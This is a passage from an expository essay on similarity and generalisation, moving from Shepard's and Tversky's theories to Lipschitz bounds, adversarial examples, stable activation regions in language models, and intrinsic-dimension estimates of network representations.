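| 10 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

If every interval has the same length, the curve is a straight line down to zero. For any smooth density p, Hong gives g″(x) = p(x)/x, which is never negative, so the curve never gets steeper as distance grows. The curve is exactly exponential only for a particular density.

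The assumptions about the space matter more. The edible berries must form one unbroken interval, and intervals must be about equally long everywhere on the scale. If edible kinds covered narrow ranges of red and wide ranges of blue, one curve could not describe both. Shepard and Kannappan argue that natural selection would favour a psychological space without such distortions. On this view, the exponential law describes how to generalise once a good representation exists, and that representation is mostly a product of evolution.

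They compare this mapping, from physical measurements to psychological space, to the one from a neural network's inputs to its hidden units. In their small network, 20 input units stand for stimuli along a line, and each hidden unit responds to a range of neighbouring inputs. After training on one stimulus, the network's response to the others decayed exponentially with distance from it. They then taught it ten responses in succession, all to the same five stimuli and to none of the rest, this time also letting the weights into the hidden units change. When they taught it a new response to just one of the five, generalisation dropped more sharply at the boundaries between the five and the rest. Training had in effect stretched the space there, though much more slowly than the network learned the responses.

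When stimuli vary along more than one dimension, the distance between them can be measured in different ways. If two stimuli differ by 3 units in size and 4 in orientation, they are 5 apart by Euclidean distance and 7 apart by city-block distance, which adds the differences. In Shepard's data, city-block distance fits attributes that people can easily consider separately, such as size and orientation, while Euclidean distance fits attributes that they perceive as a whole, such as the lightness and saturation of a colour. His theory attributes this difference to whether a region's extent along one dimension is correlated with its extent along the other. Euclidean distance therefore shouldn't be the default measure of similarity, even in a space where distance is meaningful.

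### Tversky's objections to the axioms

Ten years before Shepard published his law, Tversky (1977) questioned whether similarity behaves like a distance in *Features of Similarity*, and considered each axiom of a metric in turn.

The distance from any object to itself is zero, so every object should be equally similar to itself. Yet the probability that people judge two identical stimuli to be the same varies from stimulus to stimulus. In some recognition experiments, people mistake an object for another more often than they identify it correctly.

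Distance is also the same in both directions, but people often judge one thing to be more similar to a second than the second is to the first. When Tversky asked 69 Israeli students which phrase they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 chose the reverse. He then had two groups of 77 rate 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. A similar asymmetry appeared when people compared a variable letter with a fixed standard, with each letter shown for about a millisecond. They mistook the variable letter for the standard 17.1% of the time when the variable letter's shape was part of the standard's, and 12.4% of the time when the standard's shape was part of the variable letter's.

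Shepard's method can't detect asymmetry or differences in self-similarity, because his formula for gᵢⱼ multiplies the probabilities for the two directions together and gives every stimulus a similarity of exactly 1 to itself. Marjieh and colleagues use the same formula. They also found a few images that scored lower for generalising to themselves than to another image, attributed this to noise, and set the self-scores to 1.

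Tversky used an example to argue that dissimilarity can violate the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics (in 1977), but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If dissimilarity were a distance, the dissimilarity between Jamaica and Russia could be no greater than the sum of the other two, which are both small.

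Tversky did not claim that this example refutes the triangle inequality, because similarity ratings have no fixed zero. Suppose the dissimilarities are 2 for Jamaica and Cuba, 3 for Cuba and Russia, and 9 for Jamaica and Russia. These violate the inequality, since 2 + 3 is less than 9. Adding 4 to every number gives 6, 7 and 13, which satisfy it, and leaves the order and the differences unchanged. The example is stronger evidence against the inequality if we also accept Shepard's law, under which similarity is e^(−λd). The inequality then requires the similarity of Jamaica to Russia to be at least the product of the other two similarities. If those are both 0.7, it must be at least 0.49.

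Tversky proposed that people compare features instead. If A and B are the sets of features of objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is. The terms stand for the features the objects share, those only a has, and those only b has. If people focus on the object they are asked about, α is larger than β. Suppose someone knows 4 features of North Korea and 10 of China, including 3 in common, and all features count equally. With θ = 1, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 2, and that of China to North Korea is 3 − 2.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

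Similarity also depends on which other options are being considered. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Fixed distances from Austria to Sweden and Hungary can't explain this reversal, even if the distances don't have to satisfy the metric axioms. This is probably his most serious finding for anyone who wants to represent similarity in general with a single distance. Tversky did, however, consider symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts.

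### Keeping or replacing the distance

One reply is that people do use a distance but change how much each dimension counts. For example, suppose Jamaica and Cuba are 1 apart in geography and 9 in politics, Cuba and Russia are 9 and 1 apart, and Jamaica and Russia are 9 apart in both. If the two dimensions always count equally, the average distances are 5, 5 and 9, which satisfy the triangle inequality. If people judge each pair only by the dimension on which the two countries are closest, the distances are 1, 1 and 9, which violate it. Each fixed set of weights gives a metric, and the violation comes from switching between sets. Changing weights can also explain the Austria result, if replacing Poland with Norway makes people give more weight to the contrast between Scandinavia and central Europe. The weakness of this reply is that freely chosen weights can fit almost any result.

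Another reply adds a term for density, the number of other known objects near each point. If objects in crowded regions seem more distinct from their neighbours, and the density around one member of a pair is weighted more heavily than the density around the other, then dissimilarity is asymmetric even though the underlying distance is symmetric. The density term also makes an object's similarity to itself depend on how crowded its surroundings are.

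Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) give a Bayesian version of Shepard's account that doesn't require objects to lie in a space. Like Shepard, they ask how likely a new object is to share a property with a known one, but the objects with the property can form any set, not just an interval. This probability is the total probability of the candidate sets that contain both objects, given that the true set contains the known one. If the known object is a random example from the true set, smaller sets get more weight, because a set of n objects has a 1/n chance of producing that example.

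Suppose a computer has chosen a set of numbers between 1 and 100 and gives 60 as a random example from it. Three sets are equally likely beforehand: the 50 even numbers, the 10 multiples of ten, and the 20 numbers from 51 to 70. The chance of drawing 60 from each set gives them weights of 1/50, 1/10 and 1/20. The number 50 belongs to the first two sets, so the probability that the computer will accept it is 0.12/0.17, or 0.71. The number 51 is closer to 60 but belongs only to the last set, so its probability is 0.29. If the example is 50 instead, 60 is certain to be accepted, because both sets that contain 50 also contain 60.

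The asymmetry therefore follows from the direction of generalisation. Generalising from 60 to 50 is risky because 60 belongs to a set that 50 does not. If each candidate set is treated as a feature, the result matches a version of Tversky's feature comparison in which only the known object's distinctive features count against similarity. When the sets are intervals with no preferred location, the result is Shepard's symmetric curve. The account also permits the Jamaica example. If the candidate sets are Caribbean islands and communist states, Cuba shares one set with Jamaica and the other with Russia, but Jamaica and Russia share none.

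Because Tenenbaum and Griffiths's theory is so general, it doesn't determine which sets people consider. It explains why smaller sets should get more weight, but "multiples of ten except 20 and 70" is smaller than "multiples of ten", and hardly anyone would think of it. The theory has to give such sets a low probability from the start, whereas in Shepard's theory the structure of the space excluded them.

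### Which axioms embeddings satisfy

The cosine similarity between two embeddings is the same in either order, and so is the Euclidean distance. Neither can therefore reproduce the asymmetries that Tversky measured. They also can't express a relation such as "is a kind of", because a robin is a kind of bird but a bird is not a kind of robin.

Vectors may still contain information about asymmetry that a symmetric score leaves out. For example, if the features are feathers, wings and a red breast, "bird" can be represented as (1, 1, 0) and "robin" as (1, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.82 in both directions. But the number of shared features divided by the number of features one object has is 1 for "bird" and 0.67 for "robin". Tversky lists this ratio among the special cases of his theory. A network can compute asymmetric functions like this one, so a symmetric score between its embeddings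 does not show that it treats the relation as symmetric.

The distance 1 − cosine similarity violates the triangle inequality. Two vectors at 90° are at distance 1, but two steps of 45° between them add up to only 0.59. The gap widens with more steps, because 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2 for a small angle θ in radians. Halving the step size therefore doubles the number of steps but divides the distance of each by about four. Nine steps of 10° add up to 0.14, and ninety steps of 1° add up to 0.014.

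This rules out 1 − cos θ as the distance in the smoothness argument, at least when the inputs fill a continuous arc. Suppose the right answer changes between any two inputs by at most L times this score. Over ninety 1° steps from 0° to 90°, the answer can change by at most 0.014L in total, and this bound approaches zero as the steps get smaller. Only functions that are constant along the arc meet the condition. The angle doesn't have this problem, because the steps add up to the full 90°. Euclidean distance between unit vectors, √(2 − 2 cos θ), is also a metric. All three measures put an item's neighbours in the same order, so the choice doesn't affect a program that only looks up the nearest ones.

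This failure lets cosine similarity fit Tversky's example. If the vectors for Jamaica and Russia are perpendicular and the vector for Cuba is halfway between them, Cuba has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, while Jamaica and Russia have a similarity of 0 to each other. The angles between the vectors still obey the triangle inequality, which limits how dissimilar Jamaica and Russia can be. If Cuba had a similarity of 0.9 to each, their similarity to each other would have to be at least 0.62.

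An embedding model that processes "Austria" and "Sweden" separately gives them the same similarity whatever the other choices are, so it cannot reproduce the effect of context. In a language model that reads the whole question, the vector for a country can depend on the countries before it, so the distances can change when Norway replaces Poland.

### Comparing a model with human judgements

Researchers who compare a model's distances with human similarity must choose which human judgements to use. In a study by Marjieh and colleagues, similarity ratings correlated with judgements on a question about an enzyme at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and 0.36 for vegetables. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each pair of images had only about nine ratings for the enzyme question.

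These figures limit how well a single model can match both sets of judgements. If the two sets have correlation r, no single set of scores can have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with both. The limit is 0.92 for the animals and 0.82 for the vegetables. A model that matched the similarity ratings for vegetables perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.36 with people's judgements about which vegetables share an enzyme. The enzyme judgements are closer to what generalisation requires.

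## Whether small changes of input stay small inside a network

A language model's activations depend continuously on its input vectors, but continuity alone puts almost no limit on how much a small change can grow. A continuous function can be very steep, and any function on isolated points, such as sentences, is continuous. Whether small changes stay small depends on how much the network stretches distances, and where. The smoothness argument requires that the learned function's Lipschitz constant not be too large.

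Whether small changes of input stay small depends on how much the network stretches distances, and where. The smoothness argument holds only if the learned function's Lipschitz constant is not too large.

### How far a deep network can stretch a distance

If one map stretches distances by at most a factor L₁ and the next by at most L₂, applying both stretches them by at most L₁L₂. Ten layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 2 can therefore turn a difference of 0.001 into one of about 1, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the factor is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can multiply the length of any vector. Common nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, never stretch a distance. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, note that for networks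 built from these two kinds of step, the product of the largest singular values is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the smallest factor that limits how much the whole network can stretch any distance.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the horizontal coordinate and halves the vertical one, and the next does the reverse. The product bound is 4, but together the layers leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for networks without attention, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

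In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, can stretch distances. The bounds for its eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, not counting the normalisation steps between them. They point out that a small bound would guarantee stability, but a large one doesn't prove that any input gets stretched that much. The same calculation gives even larger bounds for language models. Each update in the residual stream adds a term f(x) to the running total x, and the map x + f(x) can stretch distances by up to 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of f. If that constant were 1 for each of the 64 attention and feed-forward updates in Llama-3.1-8B, the bound would be 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

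### Self-attention has no global constant

Kim and colleagues prove that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large, which means that no fixed number bounds the ratio of output change to input change. Their proof is easiest to follow when each token's vector is a single number. Token i then gives token j a weight proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a learned constant, and its output is the weighted average of all the numbers.

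Suppose three tokens have values 0, R and −R, and let a = 1. Because the first token's value is 0, it gives all three equal weight, and its output is their average, 0. Raising its value slightly shifts weight from −R to R. The output then changes at a rate of a times the variance of the three values, plus 1/3, which comes to (2R² + 1)/3. This rate is 1 when R is 1, 67 when R is 10, and 6,667 when R is 100. It grows without limit as R increases, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs.

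Limiting the size of the inputs restores a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant depends on the limit. Models like Llama limit the inputs to attention by first rescaling each vector to a standard size, though this rescaling can itself move two tiny vectors that point in opposite directions far apart. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that for n tokens of bounded size, the local Lipschitz constant of an attention layer, meaning the largest stretch of small changes around a given input, grows at most in proportion to √n. On real text in the early language models GPT-2 and BERT, it grew only as about n^(1/4). At that rate, 16 times as many tokens would double the constant, whereas the √n rate would quadruple it. Inputs constructed to be as bad as possible did reach the √n rate.

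### Adversarial examples

The best-known evidence that a network can be accurate and still unstable comes from image classification. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded with every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to notice, yet the network labels every altered image in their published examples "ostrich".

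Random changes to an input cause far fewer errors than changes designed to mislead the network. For a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 1.5% test error, designed changes averaging 0.065 per pixel were enough to make every answer on the training set wrong. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused 4.3%. Changes designed for one network also caused some errors in others. When two networks had trained on separate halves of the data, changes designed for one and enlarged to 0.1 gave the other an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

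Such networks are continuous by construction, although the paper describes them as "fairly discontinuous". The experiments show that they are very steep in some directions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the main cause is that networks are too linear. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, the number in a digit image, and the weights are all w or −w. Changing each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the output adds 784εw. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel and the typical effect is √784 = 28 times εw. The chosen change has 28 times the effect of the random one, although both are the same size and the function has the same slope everywhere. This ratio grows with the number of inputs.

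The effect of a change inside a language model also depends heavily on the direction of the change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, changed activations in an early layer and found that the effect on the output probabilities could be about 70 times greater in the most sensitive direction they tried than in the least sensitive. An average over random perturbations would therefore be a poor estimate of a model's worst case.

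### Plateaus and sharp transitions in language models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied how the output changes on the way from one input to another. For each pair of prompts, they recorded the vectors A and B at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final-layer vector moved.

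One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". As α increased, the output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Replacing "her" with "him" at the end of "And then she picked up the phone to call her" gave the same pattern. Between prompts that differed only in having a cloud of "mist" or a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the space contains stable regions, within which small changes have little effect, and that similar prompts tend to share a region. The second conclusion has weaker support because they divide each curve by its final value, which means a straight line shows that the change is gradual but not that it is small.

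The plateaus are a product of training. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, networks with random weights gave nearly straight lines instead of plateaus, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. The plateaus also don't correspond to the linear pieces that make up many networks' functions. A path that crossed a single boundary between plateaus switched the signs of hundreds or thousands of internal gates, each of which marks the edge of a linear piece. Janiak and colleagues report that Gemma, Google's family of open models, is an exception, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using perturbations that rotate a vector without changing its length.

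Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also use rotations. They rotate an activation through a full circle, pass every point on the circle through several layers, and measure how far the output moves per degree. Activations from real text lie in stretches where the output moves slowly, which they call basins. On a circle through two such activations, a stretch where the output moves quickly separates them. The layers therefore push the two activations apart while keeping slightly altered versions of each one close together.

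Artificial activations with the same average and the same correlations between coordinates as real ones also lie in a stretch where the output changes slowly, but pairs of them generally share one stretch, with no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished natural from artificial pairs with a score of 0.938 to 0.996 across models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) had similarly found that activations assembled from the directions of a sparse autoencoder lacked the plateaus around real ones. These regions therefore depend on more than the overall statistics of the activations.

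Networks may develop plateaus because they help correct errors. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular, and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. To compute with these features, the network must suppress the noise while still responding to features that are actually active. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reason that the network should then be more sensitive to a change along one feature's direction than to a change along a mixture of two.

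They tested this in six models with pairs of directions, such as one for gender and one for wealth, each obtained by averaging the differences between matched sentences. For each mixture they found the angle at which the output left its plateau, and they summarised the results with an exponent p, which is 2 if mixtures are as effective as pure directions and infinite if each direction has its own threshold. In Gemma-2-9B the median was 2.30 for these feature directions and 2.02 for random ones, a small but consistent difference. When the output is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture must be √2 · 2^(−1/p) times as large as a pure change to leave the plateau. With p = 2.3 that is about 5% larger, compared with 41% for separate thresholds. They argue that their directions only approximate the real features, which would bring p closer to 2. In a small artificial network where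 they knew the features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the features.

### Inputs between two words

A language model's embedding table has rows for "apples" and "bananas" but none for the points between them. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) tested models on such points. For the prompt "Are ★ red?", Llama 3's answer shifted smoothly from yes to no as ★ moved in a straight line from the "apples" embedding to the "bananas" embedding. The model classified every point on the line as a fruit. When asked for the fruit's most common colour, it answered "red" and "yellow" at the ends, but "green" for some points in the middle.

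One test of steepness used 50 pairs of objects, with four yes-or-no questions for each pair. The input moved from one object to the other in 40 steps, and the score was the steepest slope of the answer's probability divided by that probability's total range. If the path has length 1, a steady change scores 1 and a jump within a single step scores about 40. The average score over six models was 6.2, with Llama 3 at 5.0 and Phi 3 at 9.3. In about 21% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range between its values for the two real words.

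Marro and colleagues also gave each token an adjustable "duration", which multiplies its weight in attention and is normally 1. They asked models how many fruits appear in "apple apple apple apple". As they reduced the four tokens' durations, Llama 3's answer changed from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across their counting tasks, the models gave on average 2.9 times as many distinct answers as they would have if only the number of tokens mattered. Continuity guarantees that the probabilities change without a break, but it doesn't guarantee that the intermediate answers are sensible numbers.

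These inputs are still artificial. Gupta and colleagues require that the points between known values occur when a model processes ordinary text, and no text produces the embedding halfway between "apples" and "bananas". The experiment shows how a trained network responds to intermediate points it has never encountered. This is some evidence of smoothness, but it doesn't show that the network uses such points.

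### A smooth space or a set of regions

The interpolation between fruits suggests a smooth space where meaning changes gradually, while the plateaus suggest regions with boundaries. The measurements conflict less than these descriptions do, because both descriptions are of a continuous function and differ over where most of its change occurs.

Part of the steepness in the fruit experiment may come from the softmax. Suppose "yes" and "no" are the only answers, and the difference between their scores rises at a constant rate from −10 to 10. The probability of "yes" then stays near 0, climbs quickly and levels off near 1, and its steepest slope is 5 times its average slope. Marro and colleagues measured about the same ratio for Llama 3, so their result is compatible with scores that change at a constant rate. The softmax cannot explain the jumps that Janiak and colleagues found, because they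 measured the final vector before the model turns it into probabilities.

The choice of endpoints also matters. Two closely related pairs (apples and bananas, mist and dust) gave gradual changes, while the sharp jumps came mostly from prompts that call for different continuations. Finlayson and colleagues expect that activations for the same token in slightly different contexts may lie on a low-dimensional manifold, which would complicate the picture within a basin. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that a plateau could also result from the network moving a disturbed activation back onto a manifold of normal ones. The network would then suppress changes that lead off the manifold and respond gradually to changes along it. Testing this requires knowing where the manifold is, and a straight line between two activations may leave it immediately.

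Several methods, applied to several model families, provide good evidence for regions at the scale of unrelated contexts, but the plateau experiments provide little evidence about what happens when a single feature takes nearby values. Sharp transitions may not be specific to language. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features in a model that reconstructs three-dimensional objects behave approximately like discrete states.

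A network that divides its inputs into regions can still generalise from near neighbours. If its function is nearly flat inside each region and steep at the boundaries, its Lipschitz constant is large, so the nearest-neighbour bound is weak. But copying the nearest example's answer still works for every input whose nearest example is in the same region. The success of this method then depends on how many inputs lie close to a boundary, which the Lipschitz constant does not measure.

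### What the word "not" requires

Some small changes should have large effects. "The shop is now open" and "The shop is not open" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. An adversarial change to an image, by contrast, flips the network's answer while the correct answer stays the same. A network's output should therefore change sharply only where the correct answer changes. Making the network equally insensitive to all small changes would prevent it from responding correctly to "not". Negation also resembles the parity example, since a second "not" can reverse the effect of the first.

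Suppose a later step has to give "open" a probability of 0.95 for one sentence and 0.05 for the other. If the two sentences' vectors are a distance δ apart, that step needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.9/δ, which is 9 when δ is 0.1 and 90 when δ is 0.01. So either the earlier layers move the vectors apart or the later layers must have a large Lipschitz constant.

The network receives tokens, not letters, and "now" and "not" have separate rows in the embedding table, so their vectors can be far apart before the first layer. In a long document, however, one token is a small part of the input. If a later token attended equally to 1,000 tokens, changing "now" to "not" would shift the average by only a thousandth of the change's full size. If nearly all of the attention went to the changed token, almost the full change would get through. Attention can shift rapidly as the input changes,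 which allows a single word to matter but also rules out a global Lipschitz constant.

A network can separate the two sentences for one purpose without separating them for every purpose. Both are about a shop and its opening hours, so a model predicting the topic of the next sentence should treat them alike. Their vectors can differ along the one direction needed to answer the question about milk and agree along others. A single overall distance between the vectors would not show this.

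Two sentences may also share a stable region without agreeing in meaning. Janiak and colleagues define their regions by the model's output at one position, which is used to predict the next token. A full stop might well come next after either sentence about the shop, so the two could share a region there even though they contradict each other. Their example pairs show that a difference of one word can be enough to cross a boundary, but none of those words is a negation.

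Marro and colleagues come closer to testing negation. They interpolated between the logical operators AND and NAND, which give opposite answers for every pair of inputs, and found "fuzzy" operators in between, with truth values between true and false. This fits a smooth change better than a sudden switch. But the models often got the real operators wrong too, so the result is weak evidence about how they handle "not" in a sentence.

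A single token can also have a large effect when the right answer stays the same. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) follows Qwen3-4B, a small open model, through a competition mathematics problem. The model's probability of reaching the correct answer fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one. Neither token was the arithmetic mistake itself. The probability then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its work. Of the 358 solutions with at least one such drop, 32.4% still ended in the correct answer.

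## Manifolds and intrinsic dimension in network activations

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, state the manifold hypothesis as the claim that many datasets with a very large number of coordinates lie on or near a manifold of far lower dimension. Theories that predict how fast a network's error falls with more data require the intrinsic dimension of that data, and the idea that a network moves disturbed activations back onto a manifold assumes that such a manifold exists.

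Taken literally, the manifold hypothesis is true of every dataset, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points. The hypothesis rules anything out only if it also limits how sharply the manifold may bend. The usual measure is the reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally close to every point of the circle. A curve through 10,000 scattered points has to keep doubling back, so its reach is tiny. Stated precisely, the hypothesis is that the data lie, on average, within ε of some manifold with dimension at most d and reach at least τ, where d is much smaller than the number of coordinates.

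Intrinsic dimension can be estimated for raw data, such as the pixels of images. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimate a dimension of about 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Pope and colleagues (2021) also found dimensions far below the number of pixels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, according to *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026). Raw text has no obvious continuous space for a manifold to lie in.

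A second version of the hypothesis concerns a language model's input embeddings, and a third concerns the activations a network computes in context. A network's layers can rearrange their inputs, so a test of one version doesn't show whether the others are true.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Most of the measurements below use TwoNN or a closely related method. Facco and colleagues introduced TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second-nearest, r₂.

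In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. If the data have constant density around a point, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is that smaller ball's share of the volume, (1/μ)^d. The ratio r₂/r₁ therefore follows the rule

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−d)

which is a Pareto distribution with shape d, as *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021) also proves. On a curve, half of the ratios exceed 2. On a surface a quarter do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand. The density itself drops out, because packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor.

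The value of d that makes n observed ratios most likely is n divided by the sum of their logarithms. Here are five made-up points:

| r₁ | r₂ | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.336 |
| 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.531 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.916 |

The logarithms add up to 2.06, so the estimate is 5/2.06 = 2.4. This formula overestimates the dimension on average for small samples. Dividing n − 1 by the sum instead corrects this and gives 4/2.06 = 1.9. *intRinsic* (2021), a software package for these calculations, offers this unbiased estimate, a Bayesian one, and one that fits a straight line to the distribution of the ratios. Five points are still far too few, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 5.0. With 10,000 points, the margin of error is about 2% if the assumptions hold.

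Estimates of intrinsic dimension often differ across scales. A wire one millimetre thick looks three-dimensional if its sampled points are a tenth of a millimetre apart, one-dimensional if they are a centimetre apart, and three-dimensional again if it is tangled up and they are a metre apart. Noise raises the estimate at small scales, as the wire's thickness does, and curvature raises it at large scales, as the tangle does. Researchers therefore look for a range of scales over which the estimate is stable. To vary the scale, Ansuini and colleagues discard points at random, which moves the remaining neighbours farther apart. Others use GRIDE, a generalisation of TwoNN that compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th.

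Stretching the data also changes its measured dimension. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate of a manifold by a large factor makes a finite sample appear one-dimensional.

High dimensions are even harder to estimate because the median ratio gets closer to 1. It is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred, so a 1% error in a distance hardly matters in two dimensions but is larger than the ratio's difference from 1 in a hundred. Ansuini and colleagues treat any estimate above about 20 as a lower bound. Schulte and Rügamer show that estimates fall drastically further below the true dimension as it rises into the range of modern representations.

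### The rise and fall in image networks

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven categories. Within a category, the estimated dimension rose with depth and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, and ended at around ten. By their own rule, the peak values are only lower bounds.

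In the last hidden layer, the intrinsic dimension of the activations for about 2,000 training images from all categories ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on test images (r = 0.94), even though the dimension was computed without any test data. But the networks also differ in depth and design, and better designs may lower both the dimension and the error. The study didn't change the dimension of a single network while holding everything else fixed, so it doesn't show whether low dimension causes good generalisation.

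In the control experiments, an untrained VGG-16 had a flat dimension profile across its layers. When a small network learned MNIST digits with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, the dimension grew in the second half of the network instead of falling, and almost reached the maximum that the output layer allows. Compression in the later layers therefore seems to occur when labels follow a learnable rule. In a VGG-16 learning CIFAR-10, however, the last layer's dimension dropped early in training and then slowly rose again without much overfitting.

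The low-dimensional sets are also curved. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension of about 18, while capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components.

To explain the initial rise, Ansuini and colleagues brightened each MNIST image by a random amount, the same for all of its pixels. This stretches the data along one direction unrelated to which digit an image shows, and the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still reached 98% accuracy, and the estimated dimension now rose and then fell across its layers, whereas it had not risen with the original digits. The early layers of larger networks may therefore be removing dominant but irrelevant variation, such as differences in lighting, which lets the remaining variation affect the estimate.

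### Transformers

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, found a similar early peak in intrinsic dimension in transformers. They averaged the vectors over all positions in each input. In three sizes of ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, the dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32, from the smallest model to the largest, then dropped to between 5 and 7. In the two larger versions of iGPT, which predicts images pixel by pixel, the dimension dropped from 28 and 32 to 22 in both, then rose to a second, lower peak.

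The layers after the peak were the most useful. In ESM-2's low-dimensional layers, about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours belonged to the same structural superfamily, even though the comparison left out close relatives. In the last hidden layer, the figure was 40%. ImageNet categories were likewise easiest to recover near iGPT's minimum.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found that the useful layers of language models were those at the peak in intrinsic dimension. They ran 20-token passages from three collections of text through five models of about seven billion parameters and took the last token's vector at each layer. The estimated dimension was in the tens, although the vectors had 4,096 components. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20 of 32; in OPT it ran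 from about layer 17 to 23. When the words were shuffled, the dimension stayed low at every layer, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. The peak therefore depends on both the structure of the text and what the model has learned.

Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. Classifiers that detected swapped words or an out-of-place word reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the peak in intrinsic dimension, while information about sentence length was disappearing. Passages that were neighbours in one model's peak layers also tended to be neighbours in another's. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, next-token prediction tended to be better when the peak came earlier (rank correlation 0.65) and, less reliably, when it was higher (0.46, p = 0.09). The 15 combinations involve only five models, so they aren't independent, and even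 the first correlation is weaker evidence than it appears.

The two teams disagree about whether meaning emerges as the intrinsic dimension expands or as it contracts. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement is partly due to method, because Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and judged layers by nearest neighbours, not by trained classifiers. A classifier can find information that has little influence on which points are closest. Both results could therefore be right if the information is available at the peak but dominates the distances only in later layers. Valeriani and colleagues also tested Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Its intrinsic dimension had three peaks across the layers, and nearest neighbours most often shared the same sentence sentiment at the first minimum.

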